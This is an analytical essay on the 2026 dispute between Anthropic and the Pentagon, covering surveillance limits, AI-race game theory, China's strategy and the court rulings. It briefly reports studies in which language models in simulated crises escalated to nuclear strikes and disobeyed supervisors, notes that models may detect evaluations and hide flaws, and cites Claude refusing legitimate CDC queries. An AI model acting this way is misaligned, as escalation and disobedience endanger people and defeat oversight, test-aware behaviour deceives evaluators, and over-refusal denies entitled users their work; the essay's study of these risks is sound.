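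There is even less evidence that allies cooperate more readily with a country whose suppliers set limits. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Brianna Rosen of Oxford University warns that NATO and Five Eyes partners have built Anthropic's models into shared platforms. The British defence ministry gets them mainly through the contractor Palantir. These allies now face questions about whether they may keep using the models and who would pay to remove them. But those problems come from the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, so they don't show that limits make allies more cooperative.

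### Mass surveillance and what a democracy defends

The other use Anthropic refuses is mass domestic surveillance, which Amodei calls "incompatible with democratic values". He supports lawful foreign intelligence work, but he worries that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine records that may reveal little individually into a detailed picture of a person's life, and can do so for millions of people.

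Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, explains why the scale of AI surveillance matters. A linguist who understood all 22 Arabic dialects would be so rare that the National Security Agency would assign that person only to important targets. Such scarcity limits surveillance even where the law does not. An AI system that handles every dialect at once removes that limit, and listening to one more person takes almost no extra work. Laws written when analysts were scarce may now permit far more surveillance than legislators expected.

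If the United States is competing with China partly to preserve a free political system, it gives up some of what it is defending when it monitors its own population. This argument would hold even if the surveillance worked, so its supporters can accept that limiting surveillance reduces security and still think the limit is worthwhile.

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, said in Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* (2026) that Americans have always been suspicious of government surveillance and that intelligence agencies need the public to trust that they follow the law. Congress has to renew some surveillance powers, including Section 702, so an agency that lost that trust could also lose legal authority.

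The Pentagon points to the existing legal ban on mass surveillance of Americans and, O'Brien reports, says it has no interest in such surveillance. Much depends on what counts as mass surveillance. If the government may lawfully buy commercial records and analyse them with AI, an any-lawful-use clause allows it to use a company's model for that, whatever officials intend today. Rosen also points out that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners, which has long worried American allies.

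### Company policy or law

Even people who agree with Anthropic's two limits often dislike how it imposed them, because a company negotiates its terms in private and can change them, and they bind only its own customers. Rosen concludes that contracts are "not a substitute for governance frameworks". Robert Dees, a retired Army general, shares Michael's objection to company vetoes, but in *A retired general's warning* (2026) he also calls for careful guardrails on autonomy, targeting and surveillance, set by elected officials and accountable military leaders. He wants the government to invest in open models that it can inspect and control.

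In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei says that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic's exceptions concern only "high-level usage areas". That answers the charge that a company wants to approve individual missions, but not the question of who should decide which areas are off limits.

Kane and Chaudhry also consider it problematic to leave such decisions to companies. But they think the Pentagon has a weaker claim to be the sole judge of proper use when it cannot adequately test what it buys. In their view, better government testing would make it easier to give up the limits set by companies.

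### The cost of punishing a supplier

One can think Anthropic's limits were a mistake and still oppose the Pentagon's response. Anthropic says the limits withhold two uses, neither of which the Pentagon says it wants. The supply-chain risk designation is meant to remove the whole product from defence work, including intelligence analysis and planning. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the military had relied heavily on that product. But Michael disputed in his Senate testimony that the limits were so narrow.

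More than thirty former officers, officials and other public figures opposed the designation in a letter to Congress, published in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026). They accept that the United States is in an AI race "it cannot afford to lose", and argue that blacklisting a leading American company weakens its position. "Our adversaries are not similarly handicapped," they write. They also warn that other companies will see government contracts as risking "existential retaliation", and ask Congress to write the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons itself. The signatories include Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and Plummer, who was impatient with compliance reviews.

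Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told Fortune (2026) that the decision looked like "massive overreach" that would hurt the military's access to the best technology. Nakasone said, "We need Anthropic. We need OpenAI." He was defending a competitor, since he sits on the board of OpenAI, which had just won a deal for the Pentagon's classified systems.

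How much the military loses depends on how good the alternatives are. In Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China*, Horowitz says that losing access to cutting-edge AI could undermine some of the benefit of America's combat experience. But Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who signed the letter to Congress, expects comparable models to be good enough for the Pentagon's needs. If he is right, critics of the designation overestimate its harm to the military, and Michael overestimates the harm from Anthropic's limits.

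The effect on other suppliers may matter more but is harder to observe. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon signed up more AI vendors after the dispute, so there was no general boycott. But a list of vendors doesn't include companies that decided never to bid. Rosen notes that the Pentagon could have ended Anthropic's contract or reopened the bidding. Either step would have let it choose a supplier with fewer conditions without threatening the rest of Anthropic's defence business.

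## The view that racing is the greater danger

Dario Amodei refuses two military uses of Anthropic's models, but he agrees with the Pentagon that the United States must stay ahead of China. The former officers who defended Anthropic in their letter to Congress also accepted that the country is in a race. Other writers dispute this premise. They think competing to build and deploy AI with fewer checks endangers both countries, including the one that comes out ahead.

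Much of their work concerns a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, or to superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Their arguments about accidents and mistrust also apply to ordinary military software, such as a ship-recognition tool, but their arguments about losing control of a superintelligence apply much less directly.

### The security dilemma

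In a security dilemma, a state takes a step to protect itself, and a rival cannot tell whether it is preparing to attack. The rival takes precautions, which look just as threatening to the first state. Both can end up less safe although neither wanted a fight. This reasoning assumes that both states mainly want security. If one intends to attack anyway, the other is right to arm, and holding back would not reassure either side.

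A defensive system such as the Golden Dome missile shield can look offensive. A Chinese planner might worry that the United States could strike first and use the shield to stop whatever missiles China had left. China might then build more missiles or prepare to launch them sooner, and American officials would see this as a growing threat that justified the shield.

AI makes such misreadings more likely because it "escapes easy counting" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Satellites can photograph bombers and missile silos, but they cannot show whether a drone's new software lets it choose targets, or whether its developers tested that software for a year or a week. Each side has to guess what the other's systems can do, and a cautious planner will err on the high side.

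Something similar is already happening in trade. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls provoke Chinese retaliation, which leads to harsher controls. The analysts expect a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall and his co-authors name three dangers of a race to superintelligence. The first is that the United States might lose. That is a weak reason not to compete, since a country that stays out cannot win either. It is a stronger reason if China is not yet racing, because American policy might then provoke a race that the United States could lose.

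The second danger is war. A race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Because neither side could measure the other's AI, both might believe they would win. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might also attack while it still could. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that such an attack would happen. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over its data centres. But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

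Experiments with language models lend some support to the worry about automation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which five models played military or foreign-policy decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. A later study of twelve newer models had similar results, and also found that models could disobey their supervisor's commands and launch nuclear strikes. These results count more against letting a model make decisions than against using one to summarise intelligence.

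The third danger is loss of control. Developers can build a powerful system faster if they don't stop to make sure it does what they intend, so a state desperate to be first will be tempted to skip that work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. One of the three, Eric Schmidt, led a commission that pressed the American military to adopt AI quickly, and he evidently sees no contradiction between that and fearing a race to superintelligence.

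### Whether speed buys security

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, disputes the national security case for speed. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month gained is worth more to national security than removing any risk through oversight. He says this is true only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, oversight causes serious delay, and the winner gains more security than it loses through its own unsafe systems.

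He argues that a lead would not last, citing Chatbot Arena, a ranking of AI models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power, and its companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, similarly argues that Chinese labs would probably follow closely if American labs reached superintelligence first. It compares this to the United States' failure to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

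These figures are from early 2025, and a ranking of chatbots is weak evidence about targeting software. A lead of a few months might also matter a great deal if a war began during it. But if leads are short, a country that keeps its checks has less to fear, because any time it spends behind will also be short.

Abiri's evidence on delay comes from civilian regulation. The median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022, while the number of drugs it approved rose. Abiri credits fixed deadlines, clear standards of evidence and adequate funding. He also cites a British programme for testing financial products under supervision, which cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent. These cases show that a well-run review can be quick, but it still takes some time, and none of the cases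 is military. Abiri acknowledges that bad rules can be costly, and says the Dodd-Frank Act added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

His third objection is that weak oversight at home helps a country's enemies. Commercial models without safeguards already help foreign propagandists and hackers, and may soon help small groups make biological weapons. This argument supports regulating AI companies, but it supports the Pentagon's own testing only indirectly, since a foreign hacker cannot exploit a targeting tool that never leaves a classified network. The main question for military systems is how often they fail and whom the failures hurt.

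### An illustrative example

A small model with invented numbers helps show when dropping checks makes sense. States A and B each decide whether to keep or drop safety checks on their military AI. If both keep them, each scores 0. If only one drops them, it gets ahead, which adds 3 to its score and takes 5 from the other's. If both drop them, neither gets ahead.

Dropping checks also causes accidents. These lower the score of the state that dropped its checks by *c* and the other state's score by 2, perhaps because a malfunctioning drone starts a skirmish. If only one state drops its checks, it scores 3 − *c* and its rival scores −5 − 2 = −7. If both drop them, each scores −*c* − 2. In the table, A's score comes first.

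| | *c* = 2 | *c* = 4 | *c* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep checks | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A drops, B keeps | 1, −7 | −1, −7 | −3, −7 |
| A keeps, B drops | −7, 1 | −7, −1 | −7, −3 |
| Both drop checks | −4, −4 | −6, −6 | −8, −8 |
| Best choice | Drop, whatever the rival does | Do what the rival does | Keep, whatever the rival does |

When *c* is 2, A does better by dropping its checks whether B keeps them (1 instead of 0) or drops them (−4 instead of −7). The same is true for B, so both drop their checks and end at −4, although both would have had 0 if they had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The advocates of speed are right here that holding back alone is a mistake, but the race still leaves both sides worse off, as their critics say.

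When *c* is 4, each state does best to match its rival. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will drop its checks. A's expected score is −7*p* if it keeps its own checks and −1 − 5*p* if it drops them, so dropping them is better only if *p* is more than one half. At 40 percent A should keep its checks (−2.8 against −3), and at 60 percent it should drop them (−4 against −4.2). Two states with the same weapons and interests can therefore stay at 0 if they trust each other, but will end at −6 if they don't.

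When *c* is 6, accidents do so much harm that a state should keep its checks even if its rival has dropped them, because it gets −7 by keeping them and −8 by dropping them.

The dispute depends on how much accidents harm the state that uses the AI and on what that state believes about its rival. When Hegseth writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", he is in effect saying that *c* is low or that China is very likely to drop its checks. Rendall and colleagues think *c* could be enormous, because humanity might lose control of a superintelligence. Both could be right about different systems. If *c* is low for an office assistant and high for an agent that helps to carry out attacks, a government might reasonably relax its checks on the assistant but keep them on the agent.

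A government can also misjudge *c*, the harm from accidents. If *c* is really 6 but both governments believe it is 2, both drop their checks and end at −8, the worst result in the table. Hegseth's strategy doesn't require a count of failures or accidents, which makes such an error harder to notice.

The stakes of the race matter too. If leads are as short-lived as Abiri thinks, a state gains less than 3 by being ahead and loses less than 5 by being behind. If both numbers are halved, a state that would lose 2 from accidents should match its rival instead of always dropping its checks, and a state that would lose 4 should always keep its checks.

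### Where the story of a race comes from

In the middle case, convincing American officials that China was bound to drop its checks would change the best American choice even if nothing changed in China, so it matters who describes the competition and how accurately.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge University, has made the best-known critique of the claim that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. He concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that its top leaders have not made AGI a national priority. They say these leaders want AI to raise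 productivity and move the economy away from low-cost exports, and that the real race to AGI is among American companies.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, traces the story of an AI race with China to 2017. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests warned that the bill would let China take the lead. Scale AI and Palantir, which sell AI to the Pentagon, used the Chinese threat to argue for larger military AI budgets. The article also lists Amodei among those who promoted the story, because he warned that China could surpass the United States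 militarily if it built powerful AI first.

The article reports that China's AI+ Initiative, Beijing's main plan for AI, never mentions AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a large state project would require. A secret programme could escape notice, but one that needed most of China's advanced chips would be hard to hide.

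The motives of the people who tell the story don't make it false, and Transformer allows that some of them sincerely believe it. The competition is real. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves call rivalry inevitable for now. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published by the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, agrees that the competition and its risks are real but objects to the idea of a single decisive finish line. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, separate two aims that the word "race" tends to combine. They argue that the United States can try to keep a general technological advantage over China without racing to build superintelligence.

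The critique also does not address much of the asymmetry claim, which concerns how fast China puts AI into use. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that Beijing cares most about putting AI into use. If so, officials' fears of rapid Chinese adoption may be justified, even though fears of a Chinese AGI are misplaced. However, the AI+ Initiative aims mainly at the economy, so it provides little evidence of how fast the PLA is moving.

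Chinese leaders also speak of AI as decisive, separately from the PLA's doctrine of intelligentization. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2025 Gao Wen, a prominent computer scientist, called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in the party newspaper. Abiri, who quotes both, sees a "comparable, though not identical" pressure in Beijing to trade oversight for speed. In 2023, for example, regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have also said they are pursuing AGI.

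This evidence refutes the broad claim that only Americans think in terms of a contest. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that China's government is not racing to superintelligence. Xi was urging self-reliance in chips and software, and in a Politburo session in April 2025 he also warned of "unprecedented risks". The 2023 rules still require security assessments, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while officials completed one. A government can want to win a long technological competition and still insist on checks, which in China are partly meant to control what chatbots say about politics.

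### If restraint goes unrewarded

The most practical objection is that China may take advantage of American restraint without restraining itself. American officials have rejected a global pause, arguing that authoritarian rivals would ignore it, and Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that pausing would hand power to adversaries. In the example, a state that keeps its checks while its rival drops them scores −7, which is worse than the result of a mutual race in the first two cases.

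Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who has argued for racing, wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the critical moment to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan assumes that China would neither attack first nor resist American terms, and that the US government would use its lead to improve safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. Aschenbrenner's reasoning also gives both countries a motive to speed up until the critical moment.

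One reply is that a country is sometimes better off keeping its safety checks even if its rival drops them. Suppose that accidents lower A's score by 6 and B's by only 2, perhaps because B's leaders can hide them from the public. B drops its checks and scores 1, while A keeps its checks and scores −7. A has good reason to resent this, but it would score −8 if it copied B. It would do better to reduce the harm from falling behind, for instance through the deception and counter-sensing that Probasco and colleagues recommend against Chinese surveillance.

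Some safety measures also help a state most when its rival adopts them. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. For the same reason, Rendall and colleagues propose sharing methods for keeping AI under control. In the example, sharing could reduce the 2 points A loses to B's accidents, even if B gave nothing in return. But a method that makes AI more reliable may also make the rival's weapons more effective.

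In the example, the two states are equally capable, so a state that drops its checks while the other keeps them always gets ahead. But one side may have better chips or more combat experience. A state with a large lead might keep it without dropping any checks, and one far behind might drop them all and still not catch up. In both cases, dropping checks would cause accidents without giving the state an advantage.

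The example also assumes that the states meet only once. If they face the same choice repeatedly, cooperating can be the better option even when *c* is 2. Suppose each state keeps its checks until the other drops them, and then drops its own for good. A state that drops its checks first gains 1 point in that round but loses 4 in every later round, so it ends up worse off unless it values each round at less than a fifth of the one before.

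But this works only if each state can see what the other did, and military secrecy makes that difficult. Under a Cold War missile treaty, inspectors measured neutron emissions to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz say that nothing comparable exists for AI. Repetition also does less to deter cheating if one side expects a single round to settle everything. A government that believed superintelligence would bring permanent dominance would have no later rounds to fear and more reason to cheat.

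## Do AI companies' restrictions slow the US military?

The case for loosening AI companies' restrictions depends on those restrictions hindering the military. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best available test, because both sides had to present evidence to judges. No official appears to have publicly identified a mission that Anthropic's restrictions stopped. The effort to remove Anthropic's products did disrupt the government and its contractors, although the Pentagon says it has replaced nearly all of those products.

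### From a contract to a ban

Many of the facts given with dates come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. Lin describes most of these facts as undisputed. In a summary judgment ruling, that means the other side offered no real evidence against them, not that a trial has proved them.

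American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for defence work was looser than its commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had worked under those terms without calling them a security risk.

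In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From early December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Pentagon officials described a harder negotiation to The New York Times, saying that Anthropic had presented 25 pages of restrictions and took several contentious months to come down to two.

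Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had ordered in January that all AI contracts include the any-lawful-use clause, met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous for the military to use and essential to it.

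Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

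### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and that none of them had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto. OpenAI, Google, xAI and others accepted the Pentagon's terms. In May, Michael put the total at seven companies.

The full contracts are not public, so it is less clear how much freedom these deals give the military. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which suggests technical safeguards in place of some contractual bans. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, because his company had just lost the business to OpenAI.

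The military's deals with other AI companies affect how much Anthropic's limits slow it down. If a competitor supplies an equally good model for autonomous weapons, Anthropic's refusal causes little trouble beyond the need to use two suppliers. Otherwise, the refusal leaves a gap in the military's capabilities that more spending cannot quickly fill.

### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress passed the first in 2010 to protect sensitive military computer systems from sabotage by suppliers. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a similar power, but companies challenge its use directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, with opposite results so far.

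| | Designation under the 2010 law | Designation under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge suspends it | 8 April: judges decline to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Position in late November | Set aside | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

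The government first relied on a four-page memo of 2 March, in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's lawyers offered nothing to rebut this. They argued more narrowly that a hostile supplier could hide a flaw in the next version, because nobody fully understands how a large AI model works. They said the government no longer trusted Anthropic not to do this, because it had questioned a military use of Claude and publicly criticised the department. They also argued that judges should defer to the military's predictions of such risks.

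Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, defends its position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The worry about hidden flaws also has some basis. If models can detect when they are being tested, as some evaluations suggest, a flaw could go unnoticed in the Pentagon's tests.

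Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) agrees that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and negotiate its own terms. It objects to the Pentagon using a law against sabotage by hostile actors to punish an American company for its public statements and negotiating position. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice the law requires and failed to consider milder measures, such as narrower purchasing decisions.

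Lin accepted similar arguments about the 2010 law. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond. She noted that the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Michael had written the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract, although the department's rules assign that task to its intelligence chief. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin left the Pentagon free to buy from another company.

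The appeals judges showed more deference to the government. In April, they declined to suspend the second designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas returned to the problem of opacity, saying, "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

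In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a risk the 2018 law covers, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The decision did not overturn Lin's, because the two cases concern different laws. It still favours the Pentagon in practice, because one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of its contracts.

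On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its lawyers argue that the majority's reading gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Kevin Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words indicate that it had other threats in mind. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to the request. He notes that the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

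None of these judges had to decide whether Anthropic's limits slowed the military. The government's main fear was that Anthropic might tamper with a future model, which a supplier that sets no usage limits could also do.

### What removing Claude cost

Civilian agencies acted on Trump's order within days. The Treasury and the State Department cut off Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. Lin suspended the government-wide ban on 26 March, but the second designation still kept Claude out of Pentagon contracts.

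Contractors had trouble finding out what the Pentagon wanted. Government lawyers told Lin's court that the designation at issue there was fairly narrow. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they said contractors could use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for the military's national security systems unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

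In mid-July the Air Force went much further, writing to many of the largest contractors to say that all the software they used for weapons and control systems must be free of Anthropic's products by 1 September, around the end of the 180 days. Those that failed to comply would risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month the Air Force told them to "stand by" and that they did not have to remove anything for now. A Pentagon official told The New York Times that this pause was temporary and that the order to remove Anthropic across the department was absolute. Early in September, after Lin's ruling, Michael said publicly that the company was still a supply-chain risk, as Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reports.

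Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some needed to re-engineer what they sold to the government. These groups have an interest in stopping the Pentagon from treating other companies the same way. Lockheed Martin expected only "minimal impacts", because no part of its work depends on any one language model. But Lockheed sells mainly to the Pentagon, so it has good reason not to complain.

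Officials say they have replaced Claude in close to 100 percent of the military systems that used it, and that Maven no longer uses it. If the replacements work as well, losing Anthropic did little lasting damage to most military work. But no published test compares the systems before and after the change, and the Pentagon has not said how much staff time or money the change took.

Cyber operations were an exception. On 7 April, less than six weeks after the break, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. A former official told The New York Times that "panic set in" because the Pentagon had just barred itself from what could be the most powerful new cyberweapon in history. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, kept using Mythos on an "experimental" basis. One recently departed official said shutting it down would have been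 "unilateral disarmament".

The officials feared losing access to the whole product, not Anthropic's two prohibitions. The company's earlier policy for defence customers had already allowed offensive cyber operations. For these operations, the government's ban threatened military capability more than Anthropic's limits did.

### What the limits blocked

Michael's broadest complaint is about older contracts. Axios reported that he told a conference in March he had a "holy cow" moment when he found "dozens of restrictions" on models that the military was using in some of its most sensitive work. If he later described Anthropic's terms correctly to senators, the restrictions may have hampered the military in 2024 and 2025, because officers could not have used Claude for battle management and other routine military work. But Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions before the break,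 so by February 2026 the older terms were a weak reason to demand that it drop the remaining two.

The military still used Claude heavily. Axios reports that it used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and then in the war with Iran, even after Hegseth had announced the ban. The limits therefore didn't keep Claude out of combat operations, though commanders might have used it for more tasks without them.

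Officials have also described three specific incidents. During one operation, an Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude while talking to a software vendor that worked for the Pentagon. Michael took this as a sign that the company might interfere. He did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use.

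The second incident took place at a meeting on 4 December 2025, where, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the red lines. An officer with minutes to act could reasonably find that alarming, but Anthropic was offering to consider exceptions, and under a ban without them the officer could not have requested one. Michael did not describe an operation in which anyone had needed to make the call, so the delay was hypothetical.

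In the third case, in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude did refuse some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A public health agency may need to ask about dangerous diseases in ways that would look suspicious coming from a member of the public. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to adapt the model. The incident is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct legitimate work. But the agency was civilian and the refusals came from commercial safeguards, so neither of the two prohibitions caused them and an any-lawful-use clause alone would not have fixed them.

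No one has documented a mission that the limits blocked, but this is only moderate evidence that they were harmless. The government had good reason to show the courts its best example, and it could have shown the judges a classified one in secret. But a prohibition can prevent uses without leaving a record. An officer who knows that the contract excludes autonomous weapons may never propose one that runs on Claude, so Anthropic never has to refuse. Anthropic could not count such cases because it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts.

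### Google and Project Maven

The closest precedent is Google's 2018 withdrawal from Project Maven, then a new effort to analyse drone footage with software. Google's refusal was more complete than Anthropic's, because Anthropic offered to keep supplying the military for all but two uses.

After Google left Project Maven, other companies took over the work, and it grew into the system that American commanders used to find targets in Iran. Losing Google evidently did not stop the United States from building the system it wanted. It may have slowed the project for a while, but there is no public estimate of how long any delay lasted or how much better Maven would have been with Google's engineers.

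The precedent is less reassuring for frontier models, because only a handful of companies make them, whereas several could build software to recognise vehicles in drone footage. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) describes how several administrations have tried to persuade developers of new technologies to bid for defence contracts. That would be harder if the companies the Pentagon most wanted feared losing their other customers over a disagreement about terms. After the September ruling, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned of greater uncertainty for contractors. CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court.

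### Other causes of delay

Some obstacles to military AI cause measurable delays. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for the Top Secret clearance it needed to support classified projects, six times as long as Amodei and Michael spent on their emails. Anthropic also needed a separate security approval for Claude to run on government cloud systems, which it received in June 2025. Kane and Chaudhry want to speed up network accreditation, which is also slow. These periods may overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the delay.

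The military can move quickly once a supplier has passed these checks, if the official who spoke of integrating Google's Gemini within four days is right. This suggests that much of the delay comes from checking new suppliers, and that replacing an approved supplier with a new one would waste the time the government spent checking the first.

Even an approved model is of little use without the right data. A program that predicts when aircraft need repairs, for example, has to read maintenance records that may be spread across incompatible databases belonging to different offices. Hegseth's order on data sharing addresses part of this problem, but someone still has to connect and clean the data.

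Contracting and budgets cause further delay. The armed forces plan their spending years ahead, but a new AI model may be out of date within months. An office that finds a useful tool in the middle of a budget cycle may have to wait for money or divert it from other uses. Plumb, Horowitz and Scharre all blame such delays, and an any-lawful-use clause would not shorten them.

Comparing these obstacles with Anthropic's limits requires more than counting months of delay. The need for a security clearance delays every use of a product until the clearance is granted, while a supplier's prohibition blocks only the uses it forbids, for as long as it lasts. If the Pentagon urgently needed Claude for an autonomous weapon and no other model would do, a prohibition could hinder the Pentagon more than an 18-month wait. Officials have not shown that they were in that position.

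### When a supplier's limits would matter more

One company's dispute, in a year of unusually bitter politics, cannot settle whether other suppliers' restrictions slow the military. But it suggests that restrictions could do real harm, most clearly if a company whose product has no equal prohibited something the military does often. If Anthropic had refused to let the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations, for example, the agency would have had no ready replacement. The Pentagon would also have no ready replacement if every leading company adopted the same prohibition.

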